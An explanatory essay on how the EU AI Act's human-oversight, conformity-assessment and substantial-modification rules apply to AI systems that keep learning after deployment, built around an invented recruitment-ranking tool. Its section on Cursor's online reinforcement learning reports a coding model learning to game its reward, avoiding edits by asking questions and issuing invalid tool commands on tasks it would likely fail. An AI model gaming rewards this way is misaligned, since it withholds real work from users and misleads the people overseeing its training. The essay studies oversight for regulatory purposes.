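# Human oversight of AI systems that keep learning after deployment under the EU AI Act

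## How AI systems change after deployment and what the AI Act requires

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and sets its strictest requirements, including human oversight, for a class of high-risk systems. Article 14, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises, requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to override its outputs and interrupt it, for example with a stop button. The company behind the system must show that it meets the requirements before it reaches the market. Some AI systems keep changing after that because they learn from the way people use them, which raises the question of what a person can override or stop once the system differs from the one the company assessed.

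Much depends on who changes the system and who watches over it. Under the Act these are usually different people in different organisations.

### Roles and procedures

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is that it is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, and the product safety laws listed in Annex I require an outside check of that product. The second is that its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software for recruitment as examples of high-risk uses. A provider can argue that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, but it must document that assessment, and systems that profile people do not qualify for this exemption. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk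 classification were still a draft in June 2026, when the law firm Arthur Cox described them in *EU AI Act* (2026).

The provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as an employer or a hospital. The deployer assigns a natural person, the overseer, to oversee the system.

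Before a high-risk system reaches the market, it must go through a conformity assessment, which shows whether it meets the Act's requirements. For some systems, an independent organisation called a notified body takes part. For the rest, the provider alone checks its quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system in use match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

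Most Annex III systems take this second path. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states in its recitals that among Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently call for notified bodies. An employer that buys recruitment software therefore relies on the provider's own assessment of it. If the system keeps learning, any later change has to be measured against a description of the original system that the provider also wrote and checked itself.

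### An applicant-ranking tool

In this invented example, a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Its intended purpose is to help recruiters decide which applications to read first. The tool gives each application a score between 0 and 100 and sorts them by score. Recruiters start at the top and choose a shortlist for interview. The company is the provider, and it carries out the conformity assessment itself before putting the tool on the market in January 2028.

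On the first day of every month, the provider retrains the model on recruiters' shortlists from the previous month. Applicants the recruiters shortlisted count as positive examples, and those they passed over as negative ones. The retrained model replaces the old one overnight.

A retail chain uses the tool and is the deployer. It has appointed a senior member of its personnel department as overseer. The overseer can see the rankings, move applicants up or down, disregard the ranking for a vacancy, and switch the tool off for the whole chain, but cannot see the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

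Suppose the overseer finds in January that the tool scores people with career breaks too low and gets into the habit of moving them up. By June the provider has retrained the model five times. The overseer's corrections may have removed the fault, in which case the habit now favours people with career breaks. Or other recruiters' choices may have made it worse, so the habit corrects too little. The controls work as they did in January, but the overseer's knowledge of the tool is five versions out of date.

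### Five kinds of change

A system's behaviour can change after deployment in four ways besides monthly retraining. These need to be distinguished from retraining because they give the overseer different things to stop or undo.

With automatic updating, the weights change while the system is in use, without anyone releasing a new version. If the ranking tool adjusted itself after every click, two people who applied on the same afternoon could be ranked by different models. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, comes close to this with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained how the company trains Tab on the suggestions that users accept and reject. The method is reinforcement learning, in which the training algorithm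 gives each of the model's actions a numerical reward and adjusts the weights to favour actions that earned higher rewards.

In Cursor's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The method works properly only on data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users quickly. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

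Each version of Tab stays fixed for the hour or two that it is in service, so this is strictly a very fast form of periodic retraining, in which the provider trains a new version and then releases it. Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the cycle. The company gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and deploys it if quality has not dropped significantly. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

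The test is the important step in that cycle for oversight, because the provider can hold a version back at that point. But testing does not guarantee that problems are caught. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and in training it gradually learned to ask the user a question whenever an edit was risky, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor's staff had not noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward. In another case, staff had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

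Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are more likely to be caught among real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get work done complain. That is plausible for programmers, who can often tell within the hour whether an edit was any good. The argument is weaker for recruitment, where nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Coding assistance is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the oversight duty does not apply to tools like these. But the ranking tool has a slower loop of the same kind, in which training rewards whatever recruiters accept.

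Memory also changes a system's behaviour. The weights stay fixed, but the system stores notes or past cases and consults them later. Since OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in 2024, details from one conversation can shape its answers in another. A ranking tool with a memory might save a note that a store manager likes applicants who have worked for a competitor, and score later applicants accordingly. To remove the effect, somebody would have to find and delete the note, because restoring an older set of weights would leave it in place.

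A provider may also replace an underlying model. Many products are built on another company's general model, and when that company releases a successor, the product's behaviour can change without any learning on the provider's side. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in its own product, ChatGPT. If the ranking tool used a supplier's language model to summarise CVs, a similar replacement could change every applicant's score on the same day.

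Finally, a model can be locked, with fixed weights and no memory, while the world around it changes. Many applicants now write their letters with chatbots. A model that learned from older letters to treat fluent prose as a sign of ability would keep doing so after fluent prose had become easy to produce, and its scores would become a weaker indication of ability each year. The overseer could not fix this by restoring an earlier version, because the model itself would not have changed.

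### What counts as learning under the Act

The Act calls some of these changes "adaptiveness". Its definition of an AI system, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers machine-based systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Adaptiveness refers to "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use", according to the Commission's *Recital 12* page. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles.

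The Act can apply to a system whether or not it adapts after deployment. Deloitte's *Defining AI under the EU AI Act* stresses the word "may" in the Act's definition of an AI system, so a system that cannot learn can still qualify. A locked ranking tool would be a high-risk AI system just as much as the tool that the provider retrains every month.

Learning matters in other provisions of the Act, which cover high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they reach the market. Article 15 requires providers of these systems to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data that the system later receives. Under Article 43, changes that the provider specified at the initial conformity assessment do not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. The Act does not define "continue to learn", so which of the five kinds of change the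 phrase covers is a matter of interpretation.

Automatic updating counts as learning after deployment under any reading of the AI Act. A locked model falls outside that category because nothing in the system learns. Replacing an underlying model also falls outside it, because this only swaps one finished component for another.

It is less clear whether adding to a system's memory counts as changing the system. Recital 12 refers to a system that changes in use and does not mention weights, so a stored note that alters how the tool scores later applicants seems to qualify, while a plain archive of old CVs does not. The sensible test is whether the stored material changes how the system treats the next case, though no court has adopted it.

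Periodic retraining, the case that matters for the ranking tool, is the hardest. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only systems that adapt by themselves. Recital 12 supports this reading with the term "self-learning", and recital 128 does so by describing the learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The provider builds a February model and installs it in place of the January model, which does not adapt itself.

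On a broad reading, the system is the product that the retail chain bought, which stays in place from one version to the next and learns from its users every month. The purpose of the feedback-loop rule supports this reading. Retraining on recruiters' shortlists can feed a bias back into the system just as continuous updating can, and a provider should not be able to avoid the rule by grouping its updates into monthly releases. The narrow reading is also awkward to apply to Cursor, which replaces its model every two hours through a largely technical pipeline, because the model would count as one that does not continue to learn.

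The broad reading is better for Article 15, where it protects applicants, but the case for it is weaker in Article 43, where it helps the provider. However, courts are reluctant to give the same words two meanings in one law, so a provider that relies on the Article 43 concession for its monthly retraining will find it hard to deny that the Article 15 feedback-loop duty also applies.

Nobody has settled the point. The European Commission acknowledges in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The 2026 amendments left the definition of an AI system unchanged but added a list of codes for the types of system that a notified body may ask for permission to assess. One code covers "AI systems that learn from their environment". The European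 Union's legislators evidently regard such systems as a field that needs its own expertise, but they did not define the code. The code does not affect the ranking tool, because no notified body assesses recruitment software.

### The timetable and the state of the standards

None of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Parliament and Council adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The rules on classification, the requirements for systems and the obligations of providers and deployers will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk through the product laws in Annex I.

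Systems already on the market by then get a grace period, which has no end date for private users. The Act will apply to these systems only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The recitals extend the grace period to later copies of the same type and model, provided the design stays unchanged.

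This suits learning systems poorly. If the provider had first sold the ranking tool in November 2027, it could argue that monthly retraining changes the weights but not the design, because the purpose, architecture and training procedure stay the same. The text does not rule this argument out, and if it is right, the tool could drift far from its 2027 behaviour without ever coming under the oversight duty. The provider in the example cannot use the argument because it launches in January 2028.

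The main reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. These are technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draw up at the European Commission's request. Following one is voluntary, but a provider that does so is presumed to comply with the part of the Act the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

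Work on the standards is far behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

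By October 2026 one standard was ready, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the Commission's decision listing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. EN 18286 covers how a provider runs its organisation, but does not specify what an overseer must be able to see or do.

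That is the subject of another document, prEN 18229-3. In July 2026 a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed it as under development, along with the drafts on risk management, logging and bias. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft in August, and its entry for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. On 27 November the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about the drafting process in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

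A provider now designing the ranking tool for sale in January 2028 therefore has no listed standard on human oversight to follow. It has to work out from the wording of Article 14 what the retail chain's overseer will need in order to override or stop a model that changes every month.

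## Overriding and stopping a system whose behaviour has changed

Most of Article 14 applies to every high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 14* page gives the article's wording as of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build the measures into the system or leave them to the deployer, but must identify them before the system reaches the market.

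Under paragraph 4, the overseer must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand and monitor the system, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret the output, override it, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, paragraph 5 also requires two people to confirm each match.

None of these paragraphs mentions learning. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that oversight measures must also match a system's "adaptiveness", but the word does not appear in Article 14. The article's requirements for a system that keeps learning have to be inferred from the five abilities.

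### What the five abilities assume

An overseer has to understand the system's "capacities and limitations" and watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The overseer can only recognise unexpected performance by knowing what to expect. In January the provider might tell the retail chain that the ranking tool works well for warehouse jobs and badly for people who trained abroad, but by June both statements could be false. Gradual change is especially hard to spot, because each month's model may look normal beside the previous one even when the June model ranks people very differently from the January one.

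*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how changes in a system's behaviour affect its users. People learn from experience when to trust a system and where it is weak, but that knowledge is tied to the version they learned it on. Update opacity occurs when a user cannot tell why the same input now gives a different output. Sometimes nobody recorded what changed. In other cases the record is in technical files that the user never sees, or is too technical or too long to use on the job. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore reject announcing every update, which would overwhelm users with trivial changes. They propose thresholds, so that users hear about a change when it is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. For the ranking tool, the provider might alert the overseer whenever the average score of some group of applicants moves by more than five points.

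Retraining can make automation bias harder to guard against, because a warning not to rely too much on a system is of little use to someone who does not know how much reliance the current version deserves. Five months of good results can lead recruiters to trust a bad June model. Overseers can also rely too little on the current version, as with the overseer's habit of moving up people with career breaks. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) raises the concern that automation bias may distort an overseer's intentions. An overseer who is able to override the system may then see no reason to do so.

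Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests testing for this with a "forced error" mode in its non-binding guideline on human oversight. The provider builds in the mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment, and the deployer checks whether its staff catch them. For example, the ranking tool could put a plainly unqualified applicant at the top of a list. This is a good test, but passing it in January only shows that recruiters can catch the errors chosen for that test. AESIA also advises paying special attention whenever a new version of the data or the model arrives. For this tool that happens every month, so the chain would have to repeat the test regularly, with errors typical of the new model.

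People can interpret a system's output correctly only if its meaning stays the same. If recruiters shortlisted half of the applicants who scored 70 in January but only a third of those who scored 70 in June, a recruiter who still treats 70 as a safe cut-off misreads the list, although the screen looks the same. Explanations can also go out of date. AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which state what would have led to a different result, such as that one more year of experience would have put an applicant in the top twenty. Ferrario and Hatherley point to research on how such explanations lose their validity when the model changes, so advice that an applicant received in April might be wrong by May.

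Of the overseer's powers, the power to override depends least on the system behaving consistently. The overseer must be able, "in any particular situation", not to use the system or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. An overseer can move an applicant from fortieth place to fifth whichever version of the tool produced the ranking. However, an override changes only one output, so it does not undo a learned change in behaviour that affects all of them.

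Suppose the January model effectively took 5 points off an applicant's score for a career break, and the June model takes off 12. An applicant who would otherwise have scored 74 gets 62 and ranks fortieth. The overseer moves this person up to fifth, but this doesn't change the model's weights, so the next applicant with the same CV also gets 62. If 300 people with career breaks apply in June and the overseer corrects 20 of their rankings, the other 280 still lose 12 points. The corrections may influence the July model, depending on how the provider uses them in training.

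An overseer who looks at one applicant at a time may never discover the deduction. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, discusses a broader kind of supervision in *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle. If a system decided on pay rises, for example, the overseer would check that the results as a whole stayed within a set level of parity, rather than examine individual decisions. The retail chain could similarly track how many applicants with career breaks reach the top twenty each month. It needs this check as well as the power to change individual rankings.

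Learning also complicates the power to reverse an output. Wojdyło argues that when an output is irreversible, the overseer must be able to decide against using the system before the output takes effect. The example is an exam-monitoring system that removes students for cheating, since a removed student cannot sit the exam again. Learning can extend this problem to rankings, which seem easier to reverse. Once the provider has trained a new model on the resulting shortlist, putting an applicant back in the right place does not undo the training.

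### Whether the duty ends when the system reaches the market

Article 14 can be read in two ways. On the first, which could be called the design reading, the provider fulfils the duty once. It designs and develops the system for oversight, identifies the measures "before" placing it on the market, and supplies it to the deployer in a form that enables oversight. The provider in the example would show in January 2028 that an overseer could understand, override and stop the January model. Later versions would raise questions under other articles, but not under Article 14.

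If the oversight duty is read as a continuing one, the retail chain's overseer must still have the same abilities in June, because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight for as long as the system is in use.

On a related question, Wojdyło argues that deployers must still oversee a system once it is on the market, although no provision of the Act states this outright. The Act does require them to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to competent people. The instructions have to describe the oversight measures, so following them means applying those measures. Article 27 also requires some deployers to describe how they carry out oversight, which presupposes that they do so. This is convincing, but it establishes only that somebody must oversee the June model, not that the provider must keep the tool in a condition that makes oversight possible.

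Article 9 requires providers to manage risk continuously throughout the system's life. Since oversight measures have to match the risks, measures that were once strong enough may become too weak, and a provider whose own review shows this can hardly leave them unchanged. Article 15(1) requires providers to design and develop systems that perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Like Article 14(1), it governs design but requires a result that lasts. It would make little sense to say that a system complied because it was accurate when sold if it was useless a few months later.

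A defender of the design reading could fairly reply that Article 15 expressly requires consistency over time, while Article 14 does not. Perhaps the legislators wanted accuracy to last but, for oversight, wanted only override and stop controls that keep working.

The weakness of that reply is the word "effectively". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a person who rubber-stamps automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight, even if the process cannot go ahead without them. Nannini and colleagues hold that Article 14 requires effective oversight while the system is in use, not just provision for it at the design stage. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023), which assessed the Commission's original proposal for the Act, goes further, arguing that there is a legal obligation to use technical aids where effective oversight is impossible without them. AESIA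 also considers that the provider's work continues after the system goes into operation. These are the opinions of scholars and one national authority, and no court has ruled on the point.

The most persuasive reading is that Article 14 governs design, but requires a design that keeps oversight effective for as long as the system is in use. The word "before" sets a deadline for identifying the measures, not a limit on how long they must work. A provider that plans monthly retraining must therefore plan, before January 2028, how the overseer will keep up with it. It could send a short note with each new model, run a fixed set of sample applications through the old and new models so that the overseer can compare the rankings, and announce each release a few days ahead. If it does none of this and the overseer can no longer follow the system by June, the design was defective from the start.

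Changes that a careful provider could not have foreseen fall outside this reading and come under the duties to monitor and correct a system.

The readings lead to the same result when nobody can trace how a system's behaviour drifts. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement) cannot lawfully go on the market if its drift is untraceable. They wrote in April 2026, before the legislators postponed the high-risk duties, but their reasoning will hold once the duties apply. A provider that cannot trace the drift also cannot show at the outset that people will be able to oversee the system, so it fails on the design reading too. The readings lead to different results when a provider knows exactly how its model has changed but does not tell the overseer.

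Wojdyło takes the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" to mean that a system with small risks might need checking only at intervals, but warns against using the phrase as an excuse to drop any of the measures. For a learning system, the right interval also depends on how fast the system changes, since a yearly review of the ranking tool, for example, would miss eleven out of every twelve models.

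### Four meanings of "stop"

The last ability in paragraph 4 is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". It is clear what has to halt in a locked system, but "stop" could mean four things when the system keeps learning. The table applies each meaning to the career-break problem in June.

| Meaning | What happens to the ranking tool | What remains |
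|---|---|---|
| Stop acting | The tool produces no more scores, and recruiters see applications in order of arrival. | The June model, and the provider's plan to retrain it on 1 July |
| Stop learning | The provider cancels the July retraining, and the tool goes on ranking with the June model. | The 12-point deduction |
| Roll back | The provider reinstalls the January model. | The original 5-point deduction, and the shortlists that made it worse |
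| Remove what was learned | The provider finds the shortlists behind the deduction, trains a new model without them and tests whether the deduction has gone. | Any bias from data that the provider did not find |

Rolling back also discards anything useful the model learned between January and June. Unless the provider changes the training data, the next retraining may bring the larger deduction back.

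Article 14(4)(e) clearly requires the first of these. The ranking tool has an off switch that interrupts the system for the whole chain, but the overseer can't use it to control what state the tool is in when it comes back on. Suppose the provider trains a single model for several employers, and the chain's overseer switches the tool off on 10 June. The provider retrains the model on 1 July as usual. When the chain switches the tool back on, it gets a model that none of its staff have seen.

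The provision can reasonably be read as sometimes requiring a way to stop the learning as well. If a system updates its own weights while people use it, learning is part of its operation, so interrupting the system should also interrupt the learning. Switching the system off often does this already, because the system then collects no new data. The argument is weaker for monthly retraining, which takes place on the provider's computers and not in the tool that the overseer can switch off.

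Wojdyło suggests that the provision may aim only at correcting faulty operation for the future, which would allow fairly general supervision. For a system that keeps learning, the same aim would make the duty stricter, because switching the system off does not correct a fault that returns on restart. Somebody would have to freeze, replace or retrain the model before restarting it. Wojdyło does not draw this conclusion, and Article 14 does not require this reading.

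Article 14 does not define a "safe state". The ranking tool is reasonably safe when it is off, because recruiters can read the applications without it, although the work takes longer and people who applied late may suffer. AESIA asks for a mechanism that deactivates a system immediately and a business continuity plan for restoring the process that the system supports. One of its examples is a smart insulin pump, which could be dangerous to stop abruptly because the patient still needs insulin. The pump's safe state might be a doctor's fixed dosing schedule or an earlier version of the software that is known to work, so the duty to halt safely could require a rollback. The guideline gives little help on whether deactivation should also halt learning.

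The terms "stop" and "safe state" do not cover removing what a system has learned. Any duty to remove it would have to come from elsewhere, such as the rule on feedback loops or the provider's obligation to correct a system that no longer complies with the Act.

Whatever has to be stopped, the control that stops it should not depend on the part of the system that learns. Recital 73 calls, where appropriate, for built-in constraints that the system cannot override. Nannini and colleagues explain that for agents based on language models, the constraint has to be outside the model, because an instruction not to evade oversight may fail if training has rewarded the model for doing so. The ranking tool meets this condition easily, because its off switch is ordinary software that retraining does not change.

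The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, may settle some of these questions. The contents list published by DIN has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and on the transition to a safe state, so the drafters evidently distinguish reversing an output from overriding it. According to DIN's summary, the standard covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for any sector, and is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Older works, including AESIA's guideline, refer to human oversight as part of prEN 18229-1, which now deals with logging.

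A standard does not necessarily make the law more specific, though. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) found that the Commission's request for a logging standard specifies no log content beyond a reference to the Act's article on logging. If the oversight standard did little more than repeat the verbs in Article 14, providers still would not know whether "reverse" covers anything the system has learned from its output.

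### Machinery with self-evolving behaviour

Another EU law, the Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230), deals directly with learning and applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III sets safety requirements for machines, including control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. A warehouse robot that learns faster routes from experience would be an example.

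The robot's control system must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. The system must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer has to keep that data for a year. It must be possible "at all times" to correct the robot so that it stays safe. The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the robot's behaviour. The control system must also prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the robot makes while learning.

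Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given a stop command. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only make a restart possible. The control system must also support a log of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, for five years after each upload.

These requirements go further than Article 14 by limiting what the machine may learn, so that safety does not depend entirely on somebody stopping it afterwards. They also go further by requiring that people can correct the machine, not just switch it off, although the manufacturer can choose the method, such as rollback or retraining. The words "at all times" make it hard to read the duty as ending at the sale. Yet these are formally requirements about how manufacturers design and build the control system, which supports the view that a duty about design can demand a lasting result.

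Annex III is also stricter about supervision of autonomous mobile machinery. Where such a machine needs a remote supervisory function, the supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of its operation and an alert when something unforeseen or dangerous requires intervention. The machine must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active. The AI Act has no general equivalent, and Wojdyło notes that it does not expressly require providers to design systems that cannot operate without supervision.

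These rules would be hard to apply to recruitment. An engineer can mark out the space in which a robot may move and test whether the robot stays inside it. A ranking has no such natural boundary, so somebody would have to decide, for example, that the average score of applicants with career breaks may not fall by more than five points, and then keep measuring it. Another difficulty is that the Machinery Regulation's requirements are aimed at physical harm rather than discrimination.

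The European Union's 2026 amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Under Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements would have applied alongside the Machinery Regulation. Under Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and Article 14 is not among them. The Commission must instead adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the relevant requirements of the AI Act, including those on human oversight, and apply by 2 August 2028.

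The Commission will therefore have to fit Article 14's requirements into a law that already has rules for machines that learn. It could then specify what overseers of such machines must be able to stop and correct. The amendment's list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, which requires deployers to assign overseers, so a company that runs the warehouse robot may get the controls that Article 14 describes without a duty under the AI Act to appoint somebody to use them.

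### The case that the Act keeps changed systems under control

The AI Act has no rule that people must be able to correct a high-risk system at all times. Its defenders can still argue that several provisions together achieve much the same result:

1. The duty to make oversight effective lasts as long as the system is in use.
2. The provider assesses permitted changes in advance, including their effect on oversight.
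3. Any other change that affects compliance or the system's purpose triggers a new assessment.
4. Somebody notices when a change is of that other kind.

If all four premises are true, a system cannot drift far from what the provider assessed without somebody having to assess it again.

The first premise is sound on the better reading of Article 14, but it establishes less than the argument needs. The provider must design the system so that oversight stays effective, and the deployer must assign someone to carry it out. But the article doesn't specify any event, such as the release of a new model, after which the provider must update the overseer's knowledge. In June, the retail chain's overseer can still move applicants and switch the tool off, and the provider can cite these controls as evidence of compliance, even though the overseer doesn't know about the 12-point deduction. Nannini and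 colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that overseers may become a "liability sponge" and absorb the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. This risk increases each time the system is retrained without the overseer's knowledge.

The following sections examine the rules and evidence on which the other premises depend. Ferrario and Hatherley give a reason to doubt that advance assessment is enough to ensure oversight, since many changes that require no new assessment can still alter how people should understand and rely on the output. Whether that defeats the second premise depends on what providers must examine when they specify changes in advance under Article 43(4). On the third premise, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) treats a substantially modified system as in effect a "new" one, but it is unclear which learned changes count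 as substantial. The fourth premise is a question of fact as well as law. Nannini and colleagues argue that if nobody can detect how a system has drifted, the provider cannot tell whether it is still the system that passed the assessment.

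## When a learned change counts as a substantial modification

The argument that the Act keeps changed systems under control assumes that a drifting system will need a new conformity assessment once it has been substantially modified. Whether a learned change counts as substantial depends on a definition in Article 3(23), an exception in Article 43(4), and a recital that does not quite match either.

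### The test and the exception for learning

The definition, on the European Commission's page for Article 3, concerns changes to a system after it has reached the market. A provider can apply it as three questions:

1. Did the initial conformity assessment foresee or plan the change? If so, it is not a substantial modification.
2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data governance, accuracy and human oversight? If so, it is a substantial modification.
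3. If not, does the change alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system? If so, it is a substantial modification. Otherwise it is not.

Learning seldom alters the intended purpose, because the provider specifies that purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and retraining changes none of these. Even if the ranking tool learned to favour people who would accept low pay, its intended purpose would still be to help recruiters decide which applications to read first. For a system that keeps learning, whether a change counts as a substantial modification therefore depends almost entirely on the first two questions.

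The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an exception for systems that "continue to learn". Changes to such a system "and its performance" are not a substantial modification if the provider pre-determined them at the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The page still shows the wording from before the Digital Omnibus amended the article.

It makes more sense to read Article 43(4) as setting out what a provider must do before a learned change counts as foreseen. The definition of substantial modification already excludes changes that the assessment foresaw. If the two rules were independent, a provider that had failed to document a learned change could still argue under the definition that it had foreseen the change, which would make the documentation condition pointless.

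The same reasoning helps with the unsettled question of whether monthly retraining counts as "learning". If it doesn't, the ranking tool's provider cannot use the exception but can still argue that it planned the retraining. That argument should not be easier to make than a case for the exception, or providers could avoid the exception's conditions by denying that their systems learn. A court would therefore have good reason to ask for much the same evidence in both cases.

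If a learned change is a substantial modification, the system counts as a new one, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page. It then needs a new conformity assessment, even if the provider does not plan to sell it to anyone else and only the current deployer keeps using it. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue. If every retraining of the ranking tool were a substantial modification, the provider would need twelve assessments a year. However, the provider would carry them out itself, so they would not add an outside reviewer.

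### The Blue Guide

The idea of a substantial modification comes from EU product law, and the Commission explained it in the *Blue Guide*, its 2022 notice on applying EU product rules. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), by Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg, connects that notice with the AI Act. Its publisher, the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), is a Brussels think tank whose members include technology companies, regulators and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to. CERRE states that the views are the author's own. Still, companies that often update their products would gain from a high threshold for substantial modification, so Schnurr's recommendations on where to set it need more caution than his account of the law.

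Under the Blue Guide, a modified product is a new product if three conditions hold. First, its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way not foreseen in the initial risk assessment. Second, the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has risen. Third, somebody makes the product available or puts it into service. The Blue Guide has a parallel test for software, and says that updates and repairs may count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

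After a substantial modification, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the modification did not change. A new assessment of the ranking tool in June could therefore reuse January's work on logging, but the provider would have to retest how the model scores different groups of applicants.

The Blue Guide's test is whether risk has increased, while the AI Act's definition depends on whether a change affects compliance. If retraining had cut the ranking tool's deduction for a career break from 5 points to 1, it would have created no new hazard, so the tool would not count as a new product under the Blue Guide. The change might still be a substantial modification under a literal reading of the AI Act, because an improvement also affects how well the tool meets the requirements. Recital 128 states that the Act follows the established notion of substantial modification,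 which is a good reason not to count pure improvements. Such improvements may be rare, since a model that becomes fairer to people with career breaks may become less fair to people who trained abroad.

### Two gaps in the wording

Recital 128 exempts learned changes only if the provider has both pre-determined and "assessed" them, but Article 43(4) does not mention assessing them. Suppose the ranking tool's documentation states that the provider will retrain the model every month on the previous month's shortlists, and describes how. That might be enough under Article 43(4) alone, but under the recital the provider must also have examined before the launch whether models trained this way would meet the Act's requirements.

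A recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot add a condition to it. Even so, other parts of the Act suggest that the pre-determined changes must be assessed. Article 43(4) covers changes to a system's performance, and a provider can hardly determine future performance without some testing. The provider's self-assessment also covers the technical documentation, which includes the pre-determined changes. It remains uncertain how thorough the assessment has to be.

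Human oversight is one of the requirements, so a complete assessment would consider whether an overseer could keep up with the planned changes. But neither Article 43(4) nor the recital states this explicitly, and a provider could document accuracy tests without addressing oversight.

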